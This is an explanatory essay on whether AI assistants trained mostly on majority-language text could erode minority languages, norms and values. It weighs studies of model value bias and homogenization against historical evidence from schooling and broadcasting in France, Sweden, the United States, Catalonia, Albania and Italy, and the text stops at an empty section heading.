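# Can AI assistants aligned mainly to majority languages erode minority norms and values?

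## The question and the chain of causes it supposes

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answer questions and draft text in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a statistical model trained on text that is mostly in a few major languages, especially English. More than a billion people now use assistants, including people from small communities whose manners and family rules differ from those most common online. Some researchers expect wide use to erode those communities' languages, norms and values. Others think assistants could make a small language useful again in places where its use has declined.

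Suppose a man in Taiwan grew up speaking Hakka, a Chinese language spoken by a minority of the island's people, and works in Mandarin, the language of its schools, offices and government. He wants to sell a field he owns with his cousins, but his great-uncle has to agree. He asks an assistant, in Mandarin, how to bring the matter up. It sensibly suggests that he explain his reasons openly, propose equal shares and agree on a date for a decision. In his family, though, nobody asks an elder for something the elder might have to refuse. An aunt first sounds the elder out, in Hakka, over a meal. Ten years ago the man would have asked his mother instead of an assistant, and she would have told him about this custom.

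The advice may well work, but a family conversation has moved from Hakka into Mandarin, a direct way of speaking to elders has replaced a roundabout one, and equal shares have taken priority over deference. The question is whether millions of such exchanges could add up to a loss for the community, and what it would lose.

### Terms

Here Mandarin is the *majority language*, the one that dominates a state or a market, and Hakka is a *minority language*, spoken by a smaller or less powerful community within it. The man also faces a second majority language, English, because it dominates the text that models learn from. *AI is changing more than your writing*, a news article from the University of Southern California's Dornsife College, describes models that answer in other languages but still use American holidays and English-language films as examples.

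A *high-resource language* has plenty of digital text and human feedback for training AI, and a *low-resource language* has little. The number of speakers doesn't reliably predict which kind a language is. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) notes that Javanese has more than 69 million speakers but hardly appears on the platforms that matter most for training, while Icelandic, with about 320,000 speakers, has a disproportionately large digital presence.

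In *language shift*, a community replaces its own language with another, usually over two or three generations. Typically the grandparents speak mainly the old language, the parents speak both, and the children understand the old one but answer in the new. Shift involves a failure of *transmission*, the passing of a language or a norm from parents to children. It also tends to proceed by *domains of use*, the spheres of life (home, school, work, administration) in which people normally use a particular language. Family advice, for example, was a domain in which the man in Taiwan used Hakka until he typed his question.

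A *norm* is a shared expectation of how to behave, such as sending the aunt first. A *value* is a belief about what is good or important, such as the belief that an elder's dignity matters more than a quick decision. People can drop the norm and keep the value. For example, the man might call his great-uncle directly but still defer to him.

### How developers make an assistant

Developers begin with *pretraining*, in which they train a neural network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text, correcting it after each guess, until it has learned the text's patterns. The resulting model can continue a passage fluently but does not reliably answer questions, so in *instruction tuning* developers train it further on a much smaller set of requests paired with good answers. In *preference tuning*, human or AI raters then judge the model's answers, and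 developers adjust the model to produce more of what the raters prefer. The mathematics of the adjustment method affects how far minority preferences survive. *Alignment* means getting a model to behave as people want, and much of it happens in these last two stages.

A majority's norms can enter at any stage of training, through the texts that are plentiful, the people who write the example answers, or the instructions that raters follow. According to USC Dornsife, companies employ raters from many countries but train them to apply standardized Western criteria, so hiring raters abroad does not by itself keep those norms out.

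### Five links

For assistants to erode minority norms in the way that critics fear, five things have to happen:

1. The assistant's answers lean towards majority norms.
2. Speakers of minority languages use it.
3. Use changes what they write, say or think.
4. The changes pass to the rest of the community and to its children.
5. Later models learn from the changed text.

Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) put forward most of this chain in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, an opinion article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. Their subject is *homogenization*, a fall in the differences between groups or between individuals. They argue that models favour whatever is frequent in their training text, that people who write and think with the models move towards those patterns, and that the text these people then produce goes into the next round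 of training. The evidence is much better for some links than for others.

It is fairly well documented that models lean toward the values of some societies over others. Sourati and colleagues cite work in which researchers put questions from the World Values Survey and a moral questionnaire to GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, over 1,000 runs. The answers varied far less than people's answers do, and were closest to those of people in Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so this is weak evidence of how far models lean in late 2026. This link in the chain would break if models answered as the user's own community would, or asked the user which custom applied before giving advice. Telling a model whose views to give has often not been enough. For example, when researchers asked one how a person with impaired vision views immigration,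 the reply opened with a remark about being unable to see the US-Mexican border.

AI assistants are widely used. OpenAI's Adam Fry said ChatGPT had 1.2 billion active users, up 200 million in two months, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026). Google's Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users by late October, up 350 million in a year, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. Microsoft estimates that 18.8% of the world's working-age people used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026, with 28.8% in the Global North and 16.2% in the Global South, as reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

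None of these counts separates minority-language speakers from their neighbours, so there is only indirect evidence. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* finds that countries where low-resource languages dominate, such as Malawi and Laos, have lower adoption even after an adjustment for income and internet access. Weak support probably keeps monolingual people away from an assistant but leads bilingual people to use it in a majority language, and speakers of minority languages are very often bilingual. Lao is the majority language of Laos, and many of its speakers have no other language to fall back on, whereas the man in Taiwan will use Mandarin if the assistant is poor in Hakka. So although an assistant cannot change people who avoid it, the lower adoption in these countries probably doesn't break the chain for minority languages.

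The chain also supposes that using an assistant changes the writer as well as the text. Sourati and colleagues report that when language models polish Reddit posts, news articles, abstracts and personal essays, the texts converge in complexity, and it becomes harder to infer the author's politics, personality, gender or age. They also describe an experiment in which people wrote about social media with a model that researchers had set up to favour or oppose it. Participants took on the model's stance both in their writing and in their answers to an attitude survey afterwards. Closer to the present question, *Rethinking Indic AI from a Lens of Cultural Heritage Preservation* (2026) cites a study with Indian and American participants in which AI writing assistants drew people's writing towards Western norms. This link would fail if people used an assistant's wording for the occasion and then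 forgot it.

The step from users to their community and children has the least support, and Sourati and colleagues list the lack of long-term studies among their open questions. They give a reason why assistants might have a greater effect than earlier technologies: people must take in, adapt and apply ideas from schools and books for themselves, whereas an assistant does the reasoning and wording for them. This difference does not clearly support their conclusion. Parents pass on norms they have made their own, so they are unlikely to pass on a norm found only in messages an assistant drafted for them. However, they also do not pass on skills they no longer practise, such as approaching an elder properly. The effects on users might not reach their children if families used the assistant at the office and Hakka at home, or if parents kept correcting their children. Both safeguards would be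 weaker if children took their questions directly to an assistant.

With the last link, the steady pull toward majority norms can grow stronger. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) mathematically models writers who use an assistant repeatedly. The writers either converge on a single norm or each settle at a point of their own, depending on whether the developer gives them one shared assistant or personalized ones, and whether their output feeds back into training. Developers could therefore break this link by personalizing their models or by keeping machine-influenced text out of the training data, though the first four links could still do harm without it.

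This chain fits norms better than it fits languages. A model with no lean in its values could still lead people to use Mandarin instead of Hakka simply by working better in Mandarin. Such a difference in quality, cost or range of tasks is a *service gap*, and it can replace the first link in the chain when the outcome is the loss of a language.

### Three different losses

In the Hakka example, language, style and values change together, but any one of them can disappear while the other two remain. People who write about the subject often treat the three as inseparable. *Rethinking Indic AI from a Lens of Cultural Heritage Preservation* calls language the primary vehicle of cultural values and social systems, and says the way Indians use their languages reflects their emphasis on family. There is some truth in this, since Hindi has separate words for a father's younger brother and a mother's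 brother, where English has only "uncle".

A community can lose its language and still keep some of its ways of thinking, speaking and worshipping. Very few fluent speakers of Menominee remain in Wisconsin, and Menominee children grow up speaking English. Yet Sourati and colleagues note that these children often group animals by ecological ties such as a shared habitat, while European-American children tend to group them by taxonomy. On a larger scale, most of Ireland had switched from Irish to English by the end of the nineteenth century, but the Irish still speak their own form of English, in which "I'm after losing my keys" means that the speaker has just lost them. Catholic values also survived the change of language, and religious practice grew stronger in the same decades.

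People can also lose their style without changing their language or party, as when a conservative's polished post no longer reads like a conservative's. The same thing happens in speech. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025, preprint) cites research by Holliday and Reed which found that voice assistants prompt people to soften their accents.

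For values, the clearest case is probably Quebec. In the 1950s, French-speaking Quebec was a devout society of large families. Within about a generation, churchgoing collapsed and the average number of children per woman fell from around four to about one and a half. French persisted throughout, later with the support of a strong language law, so counting speakers would not have revealed this change.

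### Who expects erosion, and who expects help

Sourati and colleagues worry about whole societies as well as minorities, because they think societies depend on variety in language, perspective and reasoning. They cite work in which groups of people who reason differently outperformed groups of the ablest individuals. They also grant that variety makes coordination harder, and that a standard language can reduce prejudice against speakers of nonstandard dialects. Yalda Daryani, a social psychologist who led a related opinion article, told USC Dornsife that the losses would be permanent: "Languages, traditions, ways of thinking — once they disappear, we can't get them back". Her team does not regard AI as inherently harmful, but worries about a handful of systems mediating billions of interactions between people each day.

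Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, likewise holds that homogenization harms minorities and leaves everyone else worse off, but adds that diversity means little until someone specifies which differences matter and to whom. Rios-Sialer also points out that some homogenization is deliberate, because alignment is meant to draw a model's behaviour towards what its developers consider safe and desirable.

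AI assistants might instead help minority languages by making them more useful. *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering* (2026), a conceptual paper about Hakka, observes that a language can keep its cultural recognition while becoming less usable in the activities that organize digital life. A culturally grounded assistant might reverse that by letting people get information, finish tasks and take part in public life in Hakka. The paper calls this goal "mainstreaming without homogenization" and leaves the community to decide how its language is used. It proposes conditions under which this might happen but doesn't measure whether it has. It also warns that better support may favour a narrow range of varieties, genres or perspectives within the language. Even if the goal is met for Hakka, Sourati and colleagues could still be right about norms, because an assistant might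 tell the man in excellent Hakka to propose equal shares and set a date.

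## What schooling did to minority languages and loyalties

No one has yet studied families who have used AI assistants for a generation, so evidence on how effects pass from users to their children has to come from older cases. The best documented is schooling, which states have used for about two centuries to spread a majority language, often openly. *French* (Blanc and Kubo, 2023) quotes François Guizot, the minister who laid the foundations of public schooling in France, writing that primary schools would spread "the spirit and unity of nationality everywhere". Economists can now check how far such plans succeeded, in some cases by looking at the names former pupils gave their own children.

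### How a school reaches the home

A school causes language shift only if it changes what its pupils later speak to their own children.

Compulsory schooling reaches children whose families would have kept them away. If the school teaches in only one language, pupils learn to read, write and deal with officials only in that language. In Tornedalen, a Finnish-speaking region of northern Sweden, the state offered from 1889 to fund schools in poor parishes if they taught in Swedish. Children had to use Swedish from their first day. By 1912 Finnish was no longer taught even as a subject, and the ban on it lasted until 1957 (Sandström, 2026, *Education, Language, and Identity*).

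Punishment and shame add to the pressure. French teachers often beat pupils for speaking Breton or Occitan (the language of the south), or made them carry the *symbole*, a token of disgrace, though no law required this. Occitan speakers still call the policy *vergonha*, "shame". Such treatment can convince people that their home speech is faulty, which gives them a reason not to teach it to their children.

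Rewards influence parents more directly. *Linguistic Skills and the Intergenerational Transmission of Language* (Caminal, Cappellari and Di Paolo, 2018) models parents as preferring to speak one language with their children, but using a second part of the time if knowing both would improve the children's lives enough. Switching is easier for parents the better they speak the second language. Schooling that makes people fluent in a second language can therefore change what they later speak to their children, provided the children would benefit enough from knowing it. In Catalonia, where everyone understands Spanish, knowing Catalan as well still improves people's job prospects and earnings. Spanish speakers who learn Catalan well are also more likely to marry a Catalan speaker, and these couples must then choose which language to use with their children.

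### France after 1833

At the time of the Revolution, over 80 percent of France's population lived in the countryside, and French was a foreign language to most of them. The Guizot law of 28 June 1833 required every municipality with more than 500 inhabitants to have a primary school for boys. The state set the curriculum, approved the textbooks, inspected the schools and trained the teachers. France had three teachers' colleges in 1828 and 72 by 1834. In 1863, only 92 of 65,338 public primary schools taught in a local language.

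To find out whether this changed everyday speech, Blanc and Kubo used a linguistic atlas covering 577 French municipalities. Between 1897 and 1901 a fieldworker, Edmond Edmont, travelled the country asking local people how they usually said 1,920 words and expressions, and wrote down their pronunciation. Blanc and Kubo took fifty basic words, such as "sky", "dog" and "water". For each word they counted the fewest letters they would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the local form into the one used in a town just outside Paris, then divided that number by the length of the longer form. In ordinary spelling, for example, the southern *ceu* ("sky") becomes *ciel* in two steps, by inserting an *i* and replacing the *u* with an *l*. *Ciel* has four letters, so the distance is 0.5. Each municipality's score is its average distance over the fifty words, between 0, for speech identical to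 the Parisian, and 1.

Simply comparing places that built many schools with places that built few would mislead, because municipalities whose speech was furthest from French probably built more. Blanc and Kubo therefore used a *regression discontinuity design*, a method that takes advantage of an arbitrary cutoff. Villages of 490 and 510 people should be alike, on average, in wealth, remoteness and speech, but the law obliged only the larger ones to have a school. If distance from French varies smoothly with population except for a sudden drop at 500, the law is the likeliest cause of the drop. The equation is:

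distance = α + β × school + f(population) + ε

Here *school* is 1 for villages above the threshold and 0 for those below it, f is a smooth curve that can have a different slope on each side, and ε covers all other differences between villages. The size of the drop is β, which was estimated at between −0.09 and −0.11, depending on the shape of f. Villages just below the threshold scored about 0.5, so distance from French was about 20 percent smaller just above it.

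Blanc and Kubo treat 20 percent as a minimum for the total change since 1833, because villages below the threshold were probably moving towards French too. For example, if both kinds of village started at 0.6, and by 1900 the smaller ones had fallen to 0.5 and the larger ones to 0.4, the larger ones would have fallen by a third. A comparison made in 1900 would show only the 0.1 gap between the two groups, which is 20 percent of 0.5.

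The drop appears at 500 inhabitants and not at other cutoffs. About three quarters of it remains when Blanc and Kubo ignore accent, so villagers had changed their words as well as their pronunciation. The atlas recorded ordinary speech, so they were also using French outside the classroom. But the estimate uses only the 60 to 141 villages close enough to the threshold, fewer than the atlas covers, and the margins of error run from roughly 10 to 35 percent. A related law also barred relatives from sitting together on councils in villages above the same threshold, but that rule seems unlikely to have changed the words villagers used.

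Many villages of this size already had some teaching before 1833, so Blanc and Kubo give most of the credit to the new curriculum and the trained teachers. They find that the law had a larger effect where there were local elites, whose presence they infer from subscriptions to the *Encyclopédie* in the 1770s. Such people sat on the councils that paid for the school and supervised the teacher. The effect was also larger where enrolment rose fastest and where there were more steam engines, a sign of higher economic returns to education. Average income made no difference. These comparisons divide an already small sample, so they are only suggestive, but they fit the fact that the law did not oblige any child to attend, so French spread through schools that families chose to use.

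Assistants resemble Guizot's schools in this respect. Nobody has to use one, and nobody is beaten for writing in Hakka, but an assistant can make the majority language more rewarding to use. The French case suggests that this may be enough, although teachers also corrected French children for years.

The law seems to have affected loyalties as well. Villages above the threshold were more likely to be the birthplace of someone who won a Resistance medal in the Second World War, and less likely to be the birthplace of a Nazi collaborator. In Charles de Gaulle's 1969 referendum on giving more power to the regions, the vote in favour was 2 to 6 percentage points lower in villages above the threshold. Only 52.4 percent of voters rejected the proposal, so Blanc and Kubo conclude that it would have passed without the school policy. That is a strong conclusion to draw from Lorraine and Provence,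 neither of which gives a clear result by itself. The abstract of a later version, *The Making of France* (Blanc and Kubo, 2026), repeats the findings on language, elites and demand for education, but leaves out those on the war and the referendum, which were in the 2023 abstract.

### Schooling and language loss worldwide

In *Global predictors of language endangerment and the future of linguistic diversity*, Bromham, Dinnage and colleagues (2021) studied 6,511 languages, over 90 percent of those spoken in the world. They rated each on a seven-level endangerment scale that considers whether children still learn the language. They then tested 51 possible predictors of endangerment, from climate to official status, allowing for the tendency of related and neighbouring languages to be similarly endangered. The best predictor was the number of native speakers. Languages were also more endangered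 where people spent more years at school, where there were more roads, and where other languages nearby were endangered.

Languages that border or overlap with many others were less endangered on average, and being on an island or in the mountains did not protect a language. People in regular contact with their neighbours often speak several languages without giving up their own. Bromham and colleagues suggest that roads endanger languages because they connect remote places to towns, employers and central government. If that is right, hearing or reading a majority language does little harm by itself, and the danger comes when people need it for work and official business. An assistant that answers in Mandarin would then matter less because it exposes people to Mandarin than because it gives them a reason to use Mandarin in more of their lives.

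The link between schooling and language endangerment is only a correlation. Most countries have only national averages, so a remote village gets the same number as the capital. The figures are also recent, whereas a language may be endangered because of a massacre, or the removal of children from their parents, several generations ago. Australia and the United States have long average schooling and have lost many languages, but they also have histories of such violence and child removal. Wealth does not explain the pattern, since neither GDP per head nor life expectancy predicted endangerment. A strong central state might explain it, because it could both lengthen schooling and weaken local languages by other means. Even the best model accounts for only 34 percent of the variation.

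A causal reading is plausible because closer studies have found the same pattern. Bromham and colleagues cite one from a remote Indigenous community in northern Australia, where in every generation people with more years of schooling used the Indigenous language less. The French threshold is better evidence because it separates the effect of schools from that of wealth and geography.

Languages were no safer in countries with a policy of teaching in minority languages than in countries without one. This may reflect the design of those policies more than the effects of bilingual teaching itself. The United States' Bilingual Education Act of 1968, for instance, treated children's home languages mainly as a way to move them into English.

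### When families pushed back

Banning a language can also strengthen the identity that the ban's supporters hoped to dissolve. Economists call this *backlash*, and their best-known case is German in the American Midwest. Before the First World War, German-Americans ran a large network of church schools that taught in German, and public schools in Cincinnati and Indianapolis offered half-day German teaching. In 1919 Ohio and Indiana banned German from all elementary schools, public and private, while neighbouring Michigan and Kentucky did not.

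Fouka (2016), in *Backlash*, traced the American-born sons of German immigrants from counties along these state borders into later censuses. Using a method called *difference-in-differences*, Fouka compared men young enough to have been at school under the ban with older men in the same state, then compared that gap between states with and without a ban. This cancels out any permanent difference between Ohio and Michigan.

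The younger men in the states with a ban became more German by every measure. The names they gave their children shifted about as far as from Ted to Adelbert, and they were 7 to 9 percentage points more likely to marry another German-American. Using army records for men from the same four states, Fouka also found that the ban made German-Americans about 7 percentage points less likely to volunteer in the Second World War. Only 13 percent of the younger men volunteered. The published version of *Backlash* (Fouka 2020) reports effects in the same directions.

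Fouka's explanation is that parents who care about being German rely partly on the school to pass it on, and do more at home when the school stops. By itself this would probably make up for only part of what the school had provided. But the children also spend time with others whose parents have reacted in the same way, and they reinforce one another until the group ends up more German than before. If this is right, backlash should be stronger where families were already more attached to being German, and where Germans were few, because parents there could not count on their children having German friends. Fouka found both patterns, using the share of Lutherans in a county as a sign of attachment. Men with only one German parent fit the explanation less well. The names they chose became slightly less German, if anything, but they were just as reluctant to volunteer.

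The comparison covers only four states, and the result for marriage did not hold up under a stricter statistical test. Wartime hostility alone could also have hardened German identity, although Fouka notes that the campaign against German was about as fierce in Michigan, which never passed a ban. German did not recover as a school language even after the Supreme Court struck down the bans on foreign languages in private schools in 1923. Most church schools never went back to teaching in German.

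In Tornedalen, Swedish-only schooling seems to have made pupils resist assimilation, even as their neighbours assimilated. Sandström compared children aged 4 to 12 when a Swedish-only school opened nearby with those already too old for it, and did the same in similar villages further away. The younger group later gave their own children names that scored 1.3 points lower on a 100-point scale of Swedishness, about 6 percent below the average. The effect came mainly from men, the group whose schooling had increased. Other parents in the same villages gave children born after the opening names that were more Swedish than their older siblings' names, so the resistance seems to have come from people's own experience of the school. It was strongest where there had been no teacher before, and so probably no Finnish-language school to choose instead. The region as a whole moved to Swedish, and residents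 who still speak Finnish mostly speak it as a second language.

Backlash probably depends on people noticing what they are losing. Parents in Ohio knew what the law had taken away. A family in Taiwan whose members now take their questions to an assistant may not notice that they have stopped sending an aunt to sound out the elders, since nobody has forbidden the custom. On Fouka's account, a family that doesn't notice the loss would have no reason to teach the custom more deliberately at home.

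### Catalonia under two policies

Francisco Franco's dictatorship kept Catalan out of schools and most of public life for almost four decades. Catalan-speaking families kept using it at home and passed it to their children. The balance between Catalan and Spanish changed mainly through migration from the rest of Spain. By the mid-1970s, 40 percent of the people in Catalonia came from elsewhere, and with no Catalan in schools or the media, many of them spoke only Spanish.

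In 1983 Catalonia's regional government introduced teaching in both languages, and Catalan gradually became the main one. According to Fouka's summary, Clots-Figueras and Masella (2013) found that people taught in Catalan identified more strongly with the cause of independence and were more inclined to vote for Catalanist parties. Schooling strengthened loyalty to the region by much the same means that France had used to strengthen loyalty to the state.

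Caminal and colleagues studied which language native Spanish speakers spoke with their own children. Someone who loves Catalan culture may learn the language well and also use it at home, so comparing fluent speakers with less fluent ones could confuse the effect of enthusiasm with the effect of skill. To avoid this, they compared people by year of birth. A person born in 1960 had finished compulsory school before the reform, whereas one born in 1980 had all of it under the new system, and neither chose when to be schooled. They used native Catalan speakers, whose fluency hardly changed, to subtract other differences between the generations.

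Ten years of bilingual schooling raised Spanish speakers' spoken Catalan by about 1.1 points on a ten-point scale. Each additional point of fluency raised their use of Catalan with their first child by 0.4 on a scale from 1 (only Spanish) to 5 (only Catalan). Together these figures imply that the reform closed about a fifth of the gap between Spanish-speaking and Catalan-speaking parents. The result stayed the same when Caminal and colleagues left out people who had come to identify with a language other than their mother tongue, and when they left out mixed couples. Many parents seem to have begun using Catalan because they were now able to speak it. The method assumes that nothing else was drawing younger Spanish speakers towards Catalan, which is debatable in a region that had recently regained self-government.

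### Why the outcomes differed

Fouka (2023), in *Language policies in education and the possibility of identity backlash*, adds two more cases of backlash, against Germanization in Prussia and against secular schooling in Turkey. Fouka concludes from all the cases that such policies are more likely to succeed when the minority can realistically do what they require, when education and a majority identity bring benefits, and when the state enforces the rules strictly.

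Schooling in France changed both language and loyalty. The case fits the condition about rewards well, but the one about enforcement less well. Teachers punished children for speaking their own language, but parents could keep them at home, and Blanc and Kubo suggest that this freedom may itself have helped. The evidence from Tornedalen is consistent with this, since the reaction there was strongest where families had no other school. Perhaps strict enforcement works on people who are indifferent but backfires on those who care, because it forces them into schools they would otherwise have avoided.

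People can change their language without changing their identity when a school teaches a useful skill, as it did for many of the Spanish-speaking parents in Catalonia. Among German-Americans in Ohio and Indiana, identity changed instead. They had already assimilated fairly well by the early 1900s, so the ban on German in schools could do little except offend them.

Some policies had very little effect. Lleras-Muney and Shertzer studied English-only school laws across the United States in the same period. On average, the laws made immigrant children no more likely to speak English, stay in school or serve in the army, according to a summary by SIOE, a society of economists who study institutions. The laws improved English literacy only among children who lived in city centres or whose parents were illiterate or spoke little English. Most of the others were learning the language quickly anyway.

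Franco's schools also failed to displace Catalan in the homes of families who already spoke it. These families learned Spanish and used it in public, but the state had little control over what they said at home. Private life offers less protection against an AI assistant, because people use assistants at home and ask them about their families.

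## What radio and television did to language and to family norms

Franco's schools could not reach Catalan children at home, but radio and television could bring a majority language into the living room every evening. In this respect broadcasting is a closer precedent for AI assistants than schooling. Families chose it because they enjoyed it, and it entered the home, where passing on a language mostly takes place. Unlike an assistant, however, broadcasting gives everyone the same programme, and viewers cannot ask it for personal advice, such as how to approach a great-uncle.

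Arguments about broadcasting and language often conflate three effects. Viewers may learn another language, stop speaking their own, or keep their own but change its accent or grammar. There is good evidence that television can teach a language. It is much harder to establish its role in leading people to abandon their own, and linguists still disagree about whether it changes accent or grammar.

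### Learning Italian in Albania

In 1957 Italy's public broadcaster, RAI, built a powerful transmitter in the heel of Italy. Its signal accidentally reached parts of Albania, where Enver Hoxha's communist government had banned foreign books, films and newspapers. Albania's only television channel broadcast propaganda and a few Albanian films for four hours a day. When television sets became common in the 1970s, people turned to Italian programmes, and they kept watching after the government banned it in 1973.

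Argan and Cheysson (2024), in *Plurilingualism and Brain Drain*, used this accident to measure how much Italian people picked up. Coastal places had better reception than inland ones but also differed from them in other ways. Argan and Cheysson therefore compared municipalities within the same district, and allowed for distance from Italy, altitude and ruggedness. The differences in reception that remained came mostly from hills standing between a place and the transmitter. Albanians could not easily move to where reception was better, because the state controlled internal migration. The equation, slightly simplified, is:

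speaks Italian = α + β × signal + geography + district + ε

Here *signal* is the share of a municipality's area that Italian television reached, from 0 to 1, so β is the difference between full coverage and none. The data came from a 2005 survey in which 11,040 adults recalled which languages they had known in 1990.

Full signal coverage raised the share of Italian speakers by 7 percentage points, where only 5.3 percent of those surveyed had known any Italian. The estimate has a wide range of error, from less than 1 point to about 13. The signal had no clear effect on knowledge of English, Greek or other languages, which makes it less likely that places with good reception were simply better educated or more outward-looking.

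The true effect was probably larger than 7 points. Many people who could receive Italian television did not watch it, and the survey left out everyone who had emigrated, who had more reason to learn Italian. Among respondents' children and spouses who had moved abroad, the difference was 13 points. Viewers learned mainly from entertainment, not lessons. In March 1991, interviewers asked 311 Italian-speaking Albanians who had just arrived in Italy what they used to watch at home, and 93 percent of the programmes they named were entertainment.

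Albanians who learned Italian kept speaking Albanian, which remained the language of home, school and government. After the borders opened in 1990, however, full coverage by Italian television made people from university-educated families about 24 percentage points more likely to emigrate, though it made no difference in the population as a whole. A minority could lose educated speakers in the same way if fluency in a majority language mainly helps them build a life elsewhere.

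### Italian and its dialects

Television is supposed to have had its most famous linguistic success in Italy, where RAI began regular television broadcasts in 1954. What Italians call dialects, such as Neapolitan, Sicilian and Lombard, developed from Latin alongside Italian and are not faulty versions of it. Even speakers of two Lombard dialects may fail to understand each other. Cappelli, in *Language learning through TV*, expresses the common view that television was "a real language school" for people who could speak only dialect.

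The linguist Tullio De Mauro did much to establish this view. Bonomi, in *La lezione di Tullio De Mauro sulla lingua dei media. Grazie, Tullio*, quotes De Mauro's 1970 history of the language, which argued that television had led the educated classes to abandon dialect altogether. De Mauro thought that in small towns that urban growth and secondary schooling had barely touched, television had also given poorer people a model of spoken Italian, which a few had begun to adopt. Other scholars disagreed about how much television had done.

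*Come parlano gli italiani* (De Mauro 2005) estimates that in the 1950s 64 percent of Italians spoke only a dialect or a minority language, 18 percent alternated between one of these and Italian, and 18 percent habitually spoke Italian. By the early 2000s the figures were 5, 51 and 44 percent. Almost everyone then spoke Italian, but over half the population still used a dialect or minority language as well.

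Television arrived in Italy in the same decades as the other likely causes of the convergence on Italian. In the middle of the twentieth century, 59.2 percent of Italians over 14 had no school certificate, and by the 1990s only a few percent had none. Millions of southerners moved to the industrial cities of the north, where a Sicilian and a Piedmontese needed Italian to talk to each other. The summary of De Mauro's 2005 article lists demographic, economic and, in part, educational causes for the convergence, and does not mention television.

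The latest figures come from *L'uso della lingua italiana, dei dialetti e delle lingue straniere* (2026), a report on a survey of nearly 38,000 people by Istat, Italy's national statistics office. In 1988, 32 percent of Italians spoke only or mainly dialect at home, and by 2024 only 9.6 percent did. Yet the share speaking mainly Italian at home hardly changed between 1988 and 2015, when it was 45.9 percent. During those years, people mainly moved from dialect to a mixture of dialect and Italian. The mixture has declined only in the last decade, and 53.6 percent now speak mainly Italian at home. Immigration does not explain the trend, because Istat found the same trend among native speakers of Italian.

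Nearly every Italian household already had a television by 1988, so the arrival of television cannot explain the timing of these later changes, though it may have started a process that took generations. Access to television does not explain the differences between regions either. The same national channels reach the whole country, but 64 percent of people in Calabria still use dialect at home, alone or with Italian, compared with 22 percent in the north-west. Education is a better predictor of dialect use. Among people aged 25 and over, 20 percent of those with no more than a lower-secondary certificate speak almost only dialect at home, compared with 2.7 percent of graduates, and the gap remains when Istat compares people of the same age.

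The language parents speak matters most. When both parents use dialect at home, alone or alongside Italian, 60.8 percent of their children aged 6 to 24 also use it, compared with only 3.5 percent when both parents speak mainly Italian. Most children of dialect-speaking parents therefore still use dialect despite growing up with television, but about four in ten do not, and almost no children pick it up outside the home. If the 60.8 percent rate held and dialect speakers married only each other, a little over a third of these families would still use dialect after two generations. Marriage to Italian speakers would speed the decline.

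Two smaller studies were designed to isolate the effect of the media. From 1960 to 1968 the Italian broadcaster RAI ran *Non è mai troppo tardi* ("It is never too late"), an adult literacy programme. In *It is never too late*, Malisan (2025) compared Sicilian municipalities that received the signal at different times and to different degrees. Full coverage raised literacy by 1 percentage point, which was 18 percent of the improvement over the period. Only men clearly benefited, perhaps because women were less free to go to the communal places where people watched. The design separates the effect of television from that of school buildings and teachers, but the study measures only reading, and the programme was itself a form of schooling.

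Saladino's *Language shift in standard Italian and dialect* (1990) examined speech directly to assess how far standard Italian pronunciation had entered a rural southern dialect, and why. According to *The view from the couch*, Stuart-Smith's review of research on television and language change, the study found no correlation between this shift and people's exposure to the media.

On this evidence, television probably helped give Italians a common spoken language, just as it helped some Albanians learn Italian. This made it possible for Italian parents to raise children in the language, and schooling and migration gave them reasons to do so. Those reasons were largely absent in Albania, where Italian was useless until people could leave. An AI assistant can provide both examples of the majority language and a reason to use it.

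### Accent and grammar

Many linguists who work on English think broadcasting barely affects the core of a language, its sound system and grammar. Britons and Americans have heard standard English in their homes for about a century, yet their regional accents and grammar remain very different. Their theory is that sound changes spread through small, involuntary adjustments people make to those they are talking with, and viewers do not talk with newsreaders. People do pick up words and catchphrases from television, but they usually know they are doing it.

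Linguists elsewhere attribute more language change to the media. Stuart-Smith lists claims that radio helped to weaken Germany's regional dialects, and that broadcasting helped to spread standard forms of Danish, Dutch, Japanese and Swahili. Most of these accounts treat the media as one cause alongside education and mobility. Few researchers on either side have compared what individuals watch with how they speak, and the results are mixed. Two studies of Brazilian Portuguese found that people with more exposure to the media used more standard grammar. In Uruguay, Portuguese speakers openly looked to Brazilian television as a model, but this did not correlate with how they spoke.

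The best-known test took place in Glasgow, where two features of London's Cockney accent had begun to spread rapidly in the 1990s. One is TH-fronting, which turns "think" into "fink". The other is L-vocalisation, which turns the "l" in a word like "milk" into a vowel, so that it sounds something like "miwk". Many of the inner-city teenagers who spoke this way had little contact with London. Stuart-Smith, Pryce and colleagues (2013), in *Television can also be a factor in language change*, recorded 36 adolescents and asked what they watched, whom they knew in England and how they dressed and spent their time.

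Linguistic factors, such as a sound's position in the word, had the strongest influence on the use of the London features. The features were also more common among teenagers who took part in a local Glaswegian street style and, to some extent, among those with friends or family in England. In addition, they were more common among teenagers with strong psychological engagement with *EastEnders*, a soap opera set in London. These teenagers were emotionally involved with the programme and its characters, and didn't simply have the television on.

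Stuart-Smith and colleagues describe the soap opera as an additional factor that sped up a change already in progress. Even this claim rests on a correlation in a small group, and teenagers drawn to a tough street style might also be drawn to *EastEnders*. But the result is some evidence against the view that television can supply only words, since pronouncing "th" as "f" is a change in sounds that speakers make without much thought. The Glaswegians used the London sounds to mark a local identity, so the result doesn't show them turning into Londoners.

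The two sides disagree partly because they expect media influence to look different. In Stuart-Smith's view, the survival of English dialects is evidence against the idea that a powerful medium imprints its language on passive viewers, which researchers on mass communication gave up decades ago. Viewers interpret what they see through what they already know and take from it what suits them. Penelope Eckert, another sociolinguist, has suggested that some changes require repeated conversation, while people can take others "right off the shelf". The Glasgow features may be of the second kind, but a whole system of grammar is not.

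The conversational theory is less reassuring about voice assistants than about television, which could not converse. A voice assistant answers the user and sometimes fails to understand an unfamiliar accent.

### Broadcasting in minority languages

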